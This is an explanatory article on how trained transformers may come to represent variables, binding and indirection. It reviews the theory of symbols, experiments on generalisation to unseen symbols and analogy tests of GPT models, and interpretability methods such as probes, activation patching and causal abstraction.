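# Symbol-like mechanisms inside trained transformers

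## What a symbol is, and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, use some version of it. Symbol-like mechanisms are parts of a trained transformer that behave as if they handled variables, rules or grammatical roles, although nobody designed them to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network computes its answers, find these parts by examining and altering the numbers inside trained models.

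It is a bit surprising that such parts exist at all. Programmers, logicians and linguists describe their subjects with symbols, which are discrete units that combine in structured ways, like the words in a sentence diagram. A transformer has only vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices to multiply them by, and adding vectors, the obvious way to combine them, loses the structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then adding them gives [2.6, 1.5] for "dogs jump". But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Transformers nonetheless write working code and keep track of who chased whom, so they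 must learn some way around the problem during training.

### What a symbol system does

Three lines of code contain most of the ideas that matter here:

```
x = 7
y = x
print y
```

The program prints 7. In it, x and y are variables, placeholders that can each stand for any of many items. The value of a variable is the item it currently stands for, so after the first line the value of x is 7. Binding is the link between a variable and its value. It is usually temporary and can join unrelated things, as in "Charlie is my parrot", an everyday example from the neuroscience paper *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity*. A network cannot learn in advance that x is 7, as it can learn that Paris is in France, because x may be 3 in the next program.

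The second line requires indirection, which means using one representation as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. The line contains x but not 7, so a computer goes to the place in memory that x points to, reads the value there, and stores a copy under y. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, stress that this separates the procedure from the particular values, so the same procedure works on any input. An operation with this property is called content-independent. If the first line were changed to x = 3, for example, the second line would assign 3 to y without itself being changed.

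Newell and Simon (1975), two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the classic account of symbols in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A symbol, in their account, is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure called an expression, and a symbol system is a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys expressions. An expression designates an object if it gives the machine access to the object, so that the machine can act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Nothing fixes in advance what a given symbol may designate. The x in the program is a symbol in this sense because it gives access to 7 and could have given access to anything else. Newell and Simon also proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that any system with general intelligence would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

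"On analysis" matters, because correct answers alone leave the question open. With 26 letters and ten digits there are 6,500 programs of the three-line form above, and a table with 6,500 rows would get every one of them right with no variables anywhere. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the same point with a language of only four sentences, for which a plain list is probably the most efficient implementation. So a case that a network handles variables needs evidence from inside it. The criteria below largely follow Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

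1. The network has a representation of the variable that stays the same across values. Whatever stands for x inside it should look alike when x is 7 and when x is 3.
2. There is binding: something ties that representation to its current value for as long as the task needs it.
3. There is indirection: the network uses the variable's representation to fetch the value from another place.
4. The network's behaviour depends on these things. If a researcher reaches in and ties x to 3 instead of 7, the output should change to 3.

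The fourth item is easy to overlook but important, because a network's vectors can carry plenty of information that has no effect on its output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what the presence of information proves. The other three items also come in degrees. A representation can be nearly the same across values, or the same for common words and different for rare ones.

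### The parts of a transformer

Before a transformer processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The three-line program becomes about ten tokens. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Embeddings were 512 numbers long in the original transformer and are thousands long in large models today. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so the first x and the second have the same one. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a second vector that depends on the token's position. Many later models add position information at a different point, but they all need some source of it.

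From here on the model keeps one running vector at each position, and each layer adds something to it. A layer has two halves, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If *h* is the vector on the way in, then, leaving out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and passes *h*″ to the next layer. The attention term also draws on the vectors at other positions. The MLP term uses only this one. After any number of layers, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every component reads from it and adds to it. The vector is long enough for different components to use different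 subspaces, roughly separate sets of directions within it, and so to leave each other's information alone. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part of the design that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and a head has four learned matrices. It multiplies the residual stream at every position by the first three and gets, for each position, a query, a key and a value vector. (The name is unlucky. A value vector is whatever the head carries from one position to another, and it need not have anything to do with the value of a variable.) Then, for the position it is working on, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position, which gives a high score where the two match. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights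 to mix the value vectors. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and value vectors stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key vector. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so larger scores get most of the weight. The dot products are divided by √*d* because they tend to be large when the vectors have many entries, and very large scores would push the softmax into a range where training barely changes its output.

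Suppose *d* is 4 and a query's dot products with the keys at three positions are 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 4, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The head's result is then almost entirely the first position's value vector, with small contributions from the other two. A fourth matrix transforms this result before the head adds it to the residual stream. In a language model, a mask also prevents each position from attending to later ones, so information only flows from left to right.

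The original transformer had eight heads per layer. It is usually described as joining their outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one big matrix, which makes the heads' contributions seem hard to separate. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as each head adding its own contribution separately, which is a large part of why it makes sense to study single heads.

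The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or add facts learned in training. Newer models change the details of both attention and the MLP, for example by letting several heads share keys or by splitting the MLP into many "experts" of which only a few run at once, but the two parts still have much the same roles.

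After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The model succeeds on the three-line program if 7 gets the highest logit after "print y".

### How a later head uses what an earlier head wrote

A head in the first layer has only embeddings and positions as input, which severely limits what it can do. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models without MLPs and found that they amount to big tables of token combinations, with characteristic bugs. For example, if one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". This happens because where the head attends depends on one pair of tokens and how it affects the output depends on another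 pair, so it cannot use all three tokens jointly.

With more layers, later heads can build on earlier ones. An earlier head's output is already in the residual stream when a later head computes its queries, keys and value vectors, so it can affect any of the three. Changing the queries or keys alters where the later head attends, while changing the value vectors alters what information it carries.

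We can sketch by hand how three layers could run the program. The sketch illustrates what the parts allow, and trained models may well do it differently.

In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token two positions back and copies information about that token into a spare subspace. The position of the 7 now also stores "x", because x is two tokens before it. The position of the x in the second line also stores "y".

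In the second layer, a head computes its queries from the token at the current position and its keys from the notes. At the x in the second line, the query matches the key at the 7. The value vector at that position carries the token 7, and the head writes it to the position of the x.

In the third layer, a head at the final y makes a query for "y". The query matches the note at the second line's x, and the value vector carries over the 7 that the previous layer wrote there, which raises the logit for 7.

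None of these matrices needs to contain anything specific to 7. If the first line were x = 3, the same heads would attend to the same positions and carry a 3.

### A memory with addresses and no variables

The sketch works because the keys and the value vectors come from different matrices, so a head can match on one thing and deliver another, much as a computer looks up an address and returns the contents. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, therefore see transformers as implementing the memory-addressing procedures central to symbolic computing, and Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as a kind of read/write memory. Yang and colleagues add that the kind of binding they have in mind depends on discrete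 slots, which a transformer has because it keeps a separate vector for each token.

This gives the transformer a head start, but a memory with addresses still falls short of a variable. The slots belong to tokens, and the design has no slot for "the current value of x" or "the subject of the sentence", and no assignment operation. Unlike in ordinary computer memory, lookup is a weighted blend, so a query that half matches two keys returns a mixture of two value vectors. Training would also have to produce the subspaces that kept the notes apart from the tokens in the sketch, and space is limited. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The fixed number of layers also limits how many lookups can follow one another before the model has to produce a token. A transformer with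 random weights has every part described above but cannot run the three-line program, so if a trained one has variables, it learned them during training.

### The dispute behind the question

Whether it did matters because of a 1988 argument about what neural networks could explain. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbol system has this property almost automatically because it builds both sentences from the same pieces, whereas a network may learn one and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, even Paul Smolensky,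 a leading opponent, granted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity. They think the challenge is still unmet, and they insist that it was always to explain systematic behaviour, so a network that merely behaves well has not met it. Griffiths and colleagues see it differently, because modern networks show much of the behaviour that once counted as evidence for symbols in the mind. They suspect that the truth lies somewhere between networks simply implementing symbol systems and networks making symbols unnecessary. To find out where, they call for, among other things, a closer look at the mechanisms inside networks.

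## Testing a model on symbols it has never seen

A table with 6,500 rows could hold the answer to every version of the three-line program, but it would have no row for a program with variables named ж and ю. A rule for assignment would work on those names without any additions. So researchers often test whether a system has a rule over variables by giving it items that were not in its training data.

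The psychologist Gary Marcus built a general argument on this contrast in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). English speakers who know that "walk" becomes "walked" will turn the made-up verb "blicket" into "blicketed" without having heard it before. This ability is called free generalisation. Marcus held that people have it and that the neural networks of the time, as researchers normally used them, did not. In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) restate the requirement as a content-independent operation that also works on values outside any stored sample.

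### Infants and made-up syllables

Two years before the book, Marcus and three colleagues had tried the idea on seven-month-old infants. In the first experiment, 16 infants listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech in three-syllable sentences. Some heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while a light flashed to one side, and timed how long each infant looked towards the light. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard, for 9.0 seconds on average against 6.3.

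The infants could not rely on knowing which syllables tend to follow which, because the test syllables were new to them. Two more experiments ruled out other explanations. The first used syllables chosen so that familiar sequences of speech sounds could not help, and 15 of 16 infants preferred the sentences that broke the pattern. The second compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing the doubling. All 16 showed the same preference. A simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning in the 1990s, could not tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

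McClelland and Plaut, who build neural network models of the mind, replied that the infants might have been picking up statistical regularities. The finding itself is also in doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants and the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence that there was no effect, although they note that dozens of earlier studies had replicated or extended the 1999 result.

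So the infant results are now poor evidence that human minds start out with algebraic rules. The argument about networks doesn't depend on them, because adults can clearly complete "wo fe" with "wo" once they have seen the pattern. Yang and colleagues have since used the same kind of test on language models, giving them ABA and ABB patterns made of random tokens and tracing the circuit that solves them.

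### Why a new token defeats an ordinary network

Training changes only the weights that affect a network's output. If a token never occurs in training, its embedding stays close to its random initial values. In a plain fully connected network, the weights leading from that token's input also stay unchanged. What the network has learned about tokens A and B is stored in weights that an unseen token C does not use.

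Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, formalized this with template tasks. A template is a string with wildcards, and a different token replaces each wildcard. In the simplest task, strings that match αα get the label +1 and strings that match αβ get −1. The network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then be tested on CC and CD. A more program-like task uses "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", where the label depends on which variable the last command prints, whatever the variables are called.

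Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that Marcus was right about fully connected networks trained by standard methods, which fail on unseen symbols no matter how much training data they get. The reason is easiest to see in very wide networks, whose output for a new string depends, in effect, on how many positions it shares with each training string. Neither CC nor CD shares any position with AA or AB, so the network has no basis for treating CC and CD differently.

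Transformers also have attention heads, which compare the tokens in a string with one another. A random embedding matches itself better than it matches a different random embedding. Comparing C with C therefore gives a high score and comparing C with D gives a low one, even though training has changed neither embedding. CC produces the same pattern of matches as AA, and a later layer can learn to detect that pattern.

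The main theorem puts a limit on the error. With high probability,

|*f̂*(*x*) − *f*\*(*z*)| ≤ *C*√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ)

Here *f̂*(*x*) is the model's output for a string *x*, which may consist of unseen symbols, and *f*\*(*z*) is the correct label for the template *z* that *x* matches. *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is a small allowed chance of failure (a further chance of failure shrinks exponentially as *n* grows). *C* is a constant that depends on the task and the model's settings. ρ measures the diversity of the replacement tokens and equals one divided by the highest probability that any single token appears among them. The model will label strings of new symbols correctly if it has trained on enough examples with enough different symbols.

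The training data needs both many examples and many different symbols. Suppose each example draws two different symbols at random from a set of 100. Then ρ is 50 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.14. Halving that term takes 400 symbols, and adding more examples that use the same 100 symbols won't halve it.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which training changes only the last layer and everything before it stays random. This is far from a real language model, but the result is still relevant to the view of Chuma and colleagues that Marcus's critique applies to modern learned embeddings "without modification". Attention can compare whatever tokens are present, and the theorem shows that this comparison can be enough for tasks with fixed labels.

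### Accidental overlaps

Diversity turns out to be a rather coarse measure. The training strings AB and BC both contain B, which has no bearing on their labels but affects how similar they look to the model. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, call such an overlap a collision, and they compare a trained classifier with an ideal one that sees only the templates. Say that the ideal classifier's score for template *a* is on the correct side of zero by a margin of ε + τ, and that collisions can shift the score by at most τ, except with a small probability δ. Then, for a string *x* of fresh symbols that matches the template,

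P(*y*ₐ *f̂*(*x*) > ε) ≥ 1 − *r* exp(−*n p*ₘᵢₙ/8) − δ

where *y*ₐ is the correct label (+1 or −1), *r* is the number of templates and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the frequency of the rarest one. So the classifier will almost certainly label fresh symbols correctly, with ε to spare, as long as collisions don't use up more than τ of the margin. With two equally common templates and 200 examples, the exponential term is already below one in 100,000. Nearly everything then turns on the collisions.

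With 100 symbols, two αα strings collide (share a symbol) 1% of the time, an αα and an αβ string 2%, and two αβ strings about 4%. A single diversity score doesn't capture these differences. Guan and Bradic also show that two ways of choosing symbols can have the same symbol frequencies and the same number of collisions but lead to different generalisation, because in one of them the collisions are concentrated on a few strings. A model could therefore see many symbols in training and still do badly on new ones because of how the symbols were combined. Like the earlier theorem, this one describes a transformer whose inner layers stay random.

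### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

The answers so far have been familiar labels. An infant-style pattern such as "wo fe …" is harder because the answer is itself the new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the input is α and the correct output is also α. The model trains on A → A, B → B and so on, and then gets a new symbol, D.

Large transformers fail at this, and they get worse as their embeddings get longer. Write *L*ₜₑₛₜ for the error on the unseen symbol and *d* for the length of the embeddings. At the start of training, with learning rates that lower the training error at a bounded rate,

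∂*L*ₜₑₛₜ/∂*t* → 0 as *d* → ∞

Learning to copy the training symbols does almost nothing to help the model copy a new one. When the input is a single token, each head can attend only to that token, so it multiplies the token's embedding by two matrices, *W*ᵥ (which makes the value vector) and *W*ₒ (which transforms it for the residual stream). Training adjusts the product of these matrices along the directions of the embeddings it has seen. In a space with many dimensions, a new random embedding is nearly at right angles to all of those, so the adjustments have almost no effect on it, and the model doesn't learn a general rule for copying.

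The remedy is one extra trainable number per head. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace *W*ᵥ*W*ₒᵀ with *W*ᵥ*W*ₒᵀ + *bI*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Training can now raise *b*, and this helps every symbol at once. With suitable learning rates, the error on the unseen symbol then falls at a rate that does not vanish for long embeddings:

−∂*L*ₜₑₛₜ/∂*t* = Ω(1)

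Both results concern the start of training in a model with only an attention layer, so a bigger model may still learn to copy on its own later. There is some evidence that this happens. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had learned weights with a strong diagonal, like the identity matrix. GPT-2 also learned to tell αβα from αββ better after its normal training on text than from a random start, and they suggest such heads may be the reason. Adding the identity by hand to the query and key matrices as well cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

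### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 a more natural version of the test, with puzzles such as this one: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of puzzle. But the alphabet appears throughout the training data, which may have helped GPT-3. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, made variants less likely to occur in that data, with a scrambled alphabet or larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all of them.

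Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the most systematic comparison. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced it with an ordered list of non-letter symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. If u and b have swapped places, for example, a u c d changes to a u c e. They also made some puzzles harder by changing the form of the second string, for instance by reversing it or doubling its letters. These are the scores over all alphabets, including the normal one:

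| Correct answers | No change of form | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

(The last two columns and GPT-3's score for one change exclude the symbol alphabets.) The first column matters most. On these simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. Neither people nor models did well on the harder puzzles, so those results are weaker evidence about robustness.

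Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models failed puzzles in scrambled alphabets because solving them requires converting letters into positions, and models of that period were bad at counting items in a list. GPT-4 got 21.7% of their puzzles right. Its score rose to about the human level when it could write and run code, but was 22.5% when they told the same system not to use code. Letting GPT-4 reason in text before answering helped less than code did. When asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were at most two positions apart.

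In their preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) include one of GPT-4's solutions. The puzzle uses a reordered alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t. In the example, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, and applied the same step to k w b f, correctly getting k w b t. On one type of puzzle with steps of two, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong, and on those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

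Lewis and Mitchell don't accept that the puzzles require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter follows b in the alphabet shown, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 failed most of the analogies even though, in a separate test with both scrambled and symbol alphabets, it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

Difficulty with counting plausibly explains much of the trouble with steps of two, which the check on neighbouring letters did not cover, but it is a weaker explanation for the simplest puzzles with steps of one. GPT-4 did write the right program when it used code. However, Python has variables and an exact lookup operation, so the step that has to work for any letter took place in Python. The success with code therefore doesn't show whether the network could do the same thing with its own vectors.

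Lewis and Mitchell also gave people and models grids of digits with one cell missing. Here, replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols made little difference, with GPT-4's score going from 81.0% to 79.2%. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner cut its score to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. The symbol version left out puzzles that depend on numerical order, so the remaining rules mostly concerned which items were the same. That fits the theory above, in which attention detects sameness more easily than any other relation. New symbols seem to have caused these models much less trouble than a new order or layout.

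### Newer models and rules on grids

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately asked them for immediate answers, without step-by-step reasoning. ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a better idea of current abilities. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. A colour can mean different things in different puzzles. Griffiths and colleagues include rules on visual grids among the tasks that could help us learn more about symbolic abilities, provided the tasks differ enough from the training data and are fair to both people and machines.

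OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) replaces the still grids with small interactive environments that come without instructions. At its release, people could solve every environment, and the best models scored under 1%. Newer models have done far better on both tests.

These scores are strong evidence that language models can sometimes work out rules from unfamiliar material, but they measure the performance of whole systems. Current models usually reason at length in text before they answer, so they can write down an intermediate result and read it later, much as GPT-4 handed positions to Python.

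### Familiar tokens in a new use

Hardly any token is new to a trained language model. "Wo", "%" and ж all have embeddings learned from enormous amounts of text. These tests instead use familiar tokens in new ways, such as in an invented alphabet where "%" comes right after ж. This is a milder condition than in the theorems, where the unseen symbols keep random embeddings. It is still a reasonable test for variables, because the x in a program is also a familiar letter with a temporary role.

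However, models have already learned associations between familiar tokens, and the habit of following b with c can interfere when the alphabet in the prompt puts v after b. Similarity to known tokens can also help a model that has no general rule, so some later experiments reverse the usual roles of tokens or change their meanings from one prompt to the next.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the model found it. After several ABA examples and then "wo fe", one network might represent "the first item" as a variable and fetch its value, while another might have a head that always copies the token before the current one. Both would produce "wo". Wrong answers are ambiguous too. Guan and Bradic point out that a model may have worked out the rule but be unable to output the unseen symbol. The two sides of the letter-string dispute agree that answers alone don't settle the mechanism. Lewis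 and Mitchell leave open how people or models reach their answers, and Webb and colleagues write that a full account will have to examine the mechanisms inside.

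## How researchers look for a variable inside a network

Researchers examine the vectors inside a network as well as its answers. They can record the vectors and look for patterns, which takes little effort but shows only what information is present. They can also change the vectors partway through a computation and observe the output, which gives evidence about what the network uses but has its own problems.

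### Probes

A probe is a small model, often a single matrix, that learns to predict some property of the input from a network's internal vectors. For the three-line program, a researcher could run the network on thousands of versions, record the residual stream at the last y, and train a probe to predict the value of y from it. If the probe is accurate on programs it was not trained on, the value of y can be recovered from the residual stream at that position.

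Even when a probe can predict a property from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that the information could be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it. The probe could also be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

A flexible probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb, which requires only a vector that identifies the word. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the researcher trains the same kind of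 probe on these labels. Knowledge of grammar can't help predict them, so a good score suggests that the probe is memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is a good reason to start with simple probes.

Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by this gap, called selectivity, but other tests contradicted that ranking. The problem is probably that the random labels depend on the word, and the network's vectors encode which word it is.

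It helps to design the control around the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

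Researchers can also turn a probe into a test of use by deleting what it found. If *w* is the probe's direction and *h* the network's vector, amnesic probing replaces *h* with

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and lets the network carry on. If performance drops, the deleted information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the network may have another copy elsewhere.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

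Representational similarity analysis starts from predictions about which vectors should be similar. Yang and colleagues used it on their ABA and ABB patterns. For example, with the random tokens "ks" and "ixe", the right answers to four prompts might be ks as the first item, ks as the second item, ixe as the first item, and ixe as the second item. If a head's output encodes the variable, the two "first item" prompts should give similar vectors even though their answers differ. If it encodes the token, the two ks prompts should give similar vectors even though ks has a different role in each.

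The researcher writes each prediction as a grid of ones and zeros covering every pair of prompts. They fill a second grid with the measured similarities and correlate it with each prediction, leaving out each vector's comparison with itself. Yang and colleagues did this for 40 sets of tokens. For one group of heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the measured grid had a correlation of 0.69 with "same variable" and 0.03 with "same token". For another group the correlations were 0.56 and 0.24, so those heads' outputs mostly followed the variable but still depended somewhat on the token. Yang and colleagues then trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98% of the time for both groups, which suggests that part of each vector is the same whatever the tokens are.

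This is good evidence for the first criterion, a representation that stays the same across values, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that representation. The grid also can't distinguish a code for the variable from a code for the rule, because in these prompts the answer is always the first item when the rule is ABA and the second when it is ABB.

### Activation patching and the mediation score

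In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. The choice of inputs determines what the result means. Yang and colleagues used pairs like these:

- "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe …" follows ABA, so the answer is ks.
- "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks …" follows ABB, so the answer is again ks.

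If a head carries the rule or the variable, copying its output from the second run into the first should make the network treat "ks ixe …" as an ABB pattern and answer ixe. Neither prompt has ixe as its answer, so a head that carries only the answer token can't produce this change.

The causal mediation score measures how far the output moves. Write ℓ for the logits in the ordinary first run and ℓ′ for the logits after patching, with *y* as the original answer and *y*\* as the answer that the patch should produce:

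*s* = (ℓ′(*y*\*) − ℓ′(*y*)) − (ℓ(*y*\*) − ℓ(*y*))

Here is a case with invented logits:

| | ixe (expected answer) | ks (original answer) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Patched | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The score is 1 − (−4) = 5. The patch has multiplied the odds of ixe against ks by *e*⁵, or about 148, and made ixe the more likely of the two. A positive score doesn't always mean a changed answer. If the patched logits had been 4 and 5, the score would have been 3, but ks would have remained more likely.

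Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so testing each one at the usual 5% level would flag about 256 by chance. Yang and colleagues avoided this by randomly swapping patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and setting a threshold that the highest score among all the heads would exceed by chance less than 5% of the time.

A head that passes carries something that differs between the two inputs and affects the answer. A head that fails may still matter, because the network may store the same information in several places or have backup components that take over.

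### Ablation

Researchers use ablation, which means switching a component off, to test whether the network's performance depends on it. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by mediation score and switched them off one after another, starting with the highest, on 40 prompts that they had not used for patching. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing enough of any network breaks it, so this result needed controls. They ran two, removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers in one and random heads in the other. In both, they had to remove almost every head in the model before the probability fell as far.

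Removing even a few heads can hurt a network's performance for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. For example, a head might always add between 9 and 11 to some direction in the residual stream, with the useful information carried by the variation within that range. Setting the head's output to zero removes this information, but it also shifts the input to later layers by about 10, far outside its usual range. Replacing the output with its average, or with the head's output on another input, disturbs the later layers less. Other interventions can also push activations outside their usual range, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem.

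Researchers also test whether the proposed circuit (a set of components that work together) is sufficient to produce the behaviour, by keeping it intact and disrupting everything else. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

All of these methods can find parts that matter without establishing what those parts compute. Interchange interventions start from an explicit algorithm. For the three-line program, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, the value of x. If x is 7 in the base input and 3 in the source input, overwriting the algorithm's variable with its source value makes the algorithm print 3. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether it also prints 3. Interchange intervention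 accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the theory behind this in *Causal Abstraction*. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a part of the network and a rule for translating that part's states into the variable's values. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually accept an alignment if the two results match in a high percentage of cases.

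The part in question is often not a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network for "*p* and *q*", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1 and the source input is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. Replacing *p* in the algorithm with its source value gives "true and true", which is true. But copying *h*₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs false. This happens because the hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, replace the first number with the source's, and rotate forward again, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs true, as the algorithm does.

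Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It freezes the network and uses gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to learn directions along which a swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. If the columns of *P* are these directions (perpendicular and of length one), the patched state is

*h*ₚₐₜ = *h*ᵦₐₛₑ + *PP*ᵀ(*h*ₛₒᵤᵣ − *h*ᵦₐₛₑ)

where *h*ᵦₐₛₑ and *h*ₛₒᵤᵣ are the states on the base and source inputs. Everything outside the chosen directions stays as it was.

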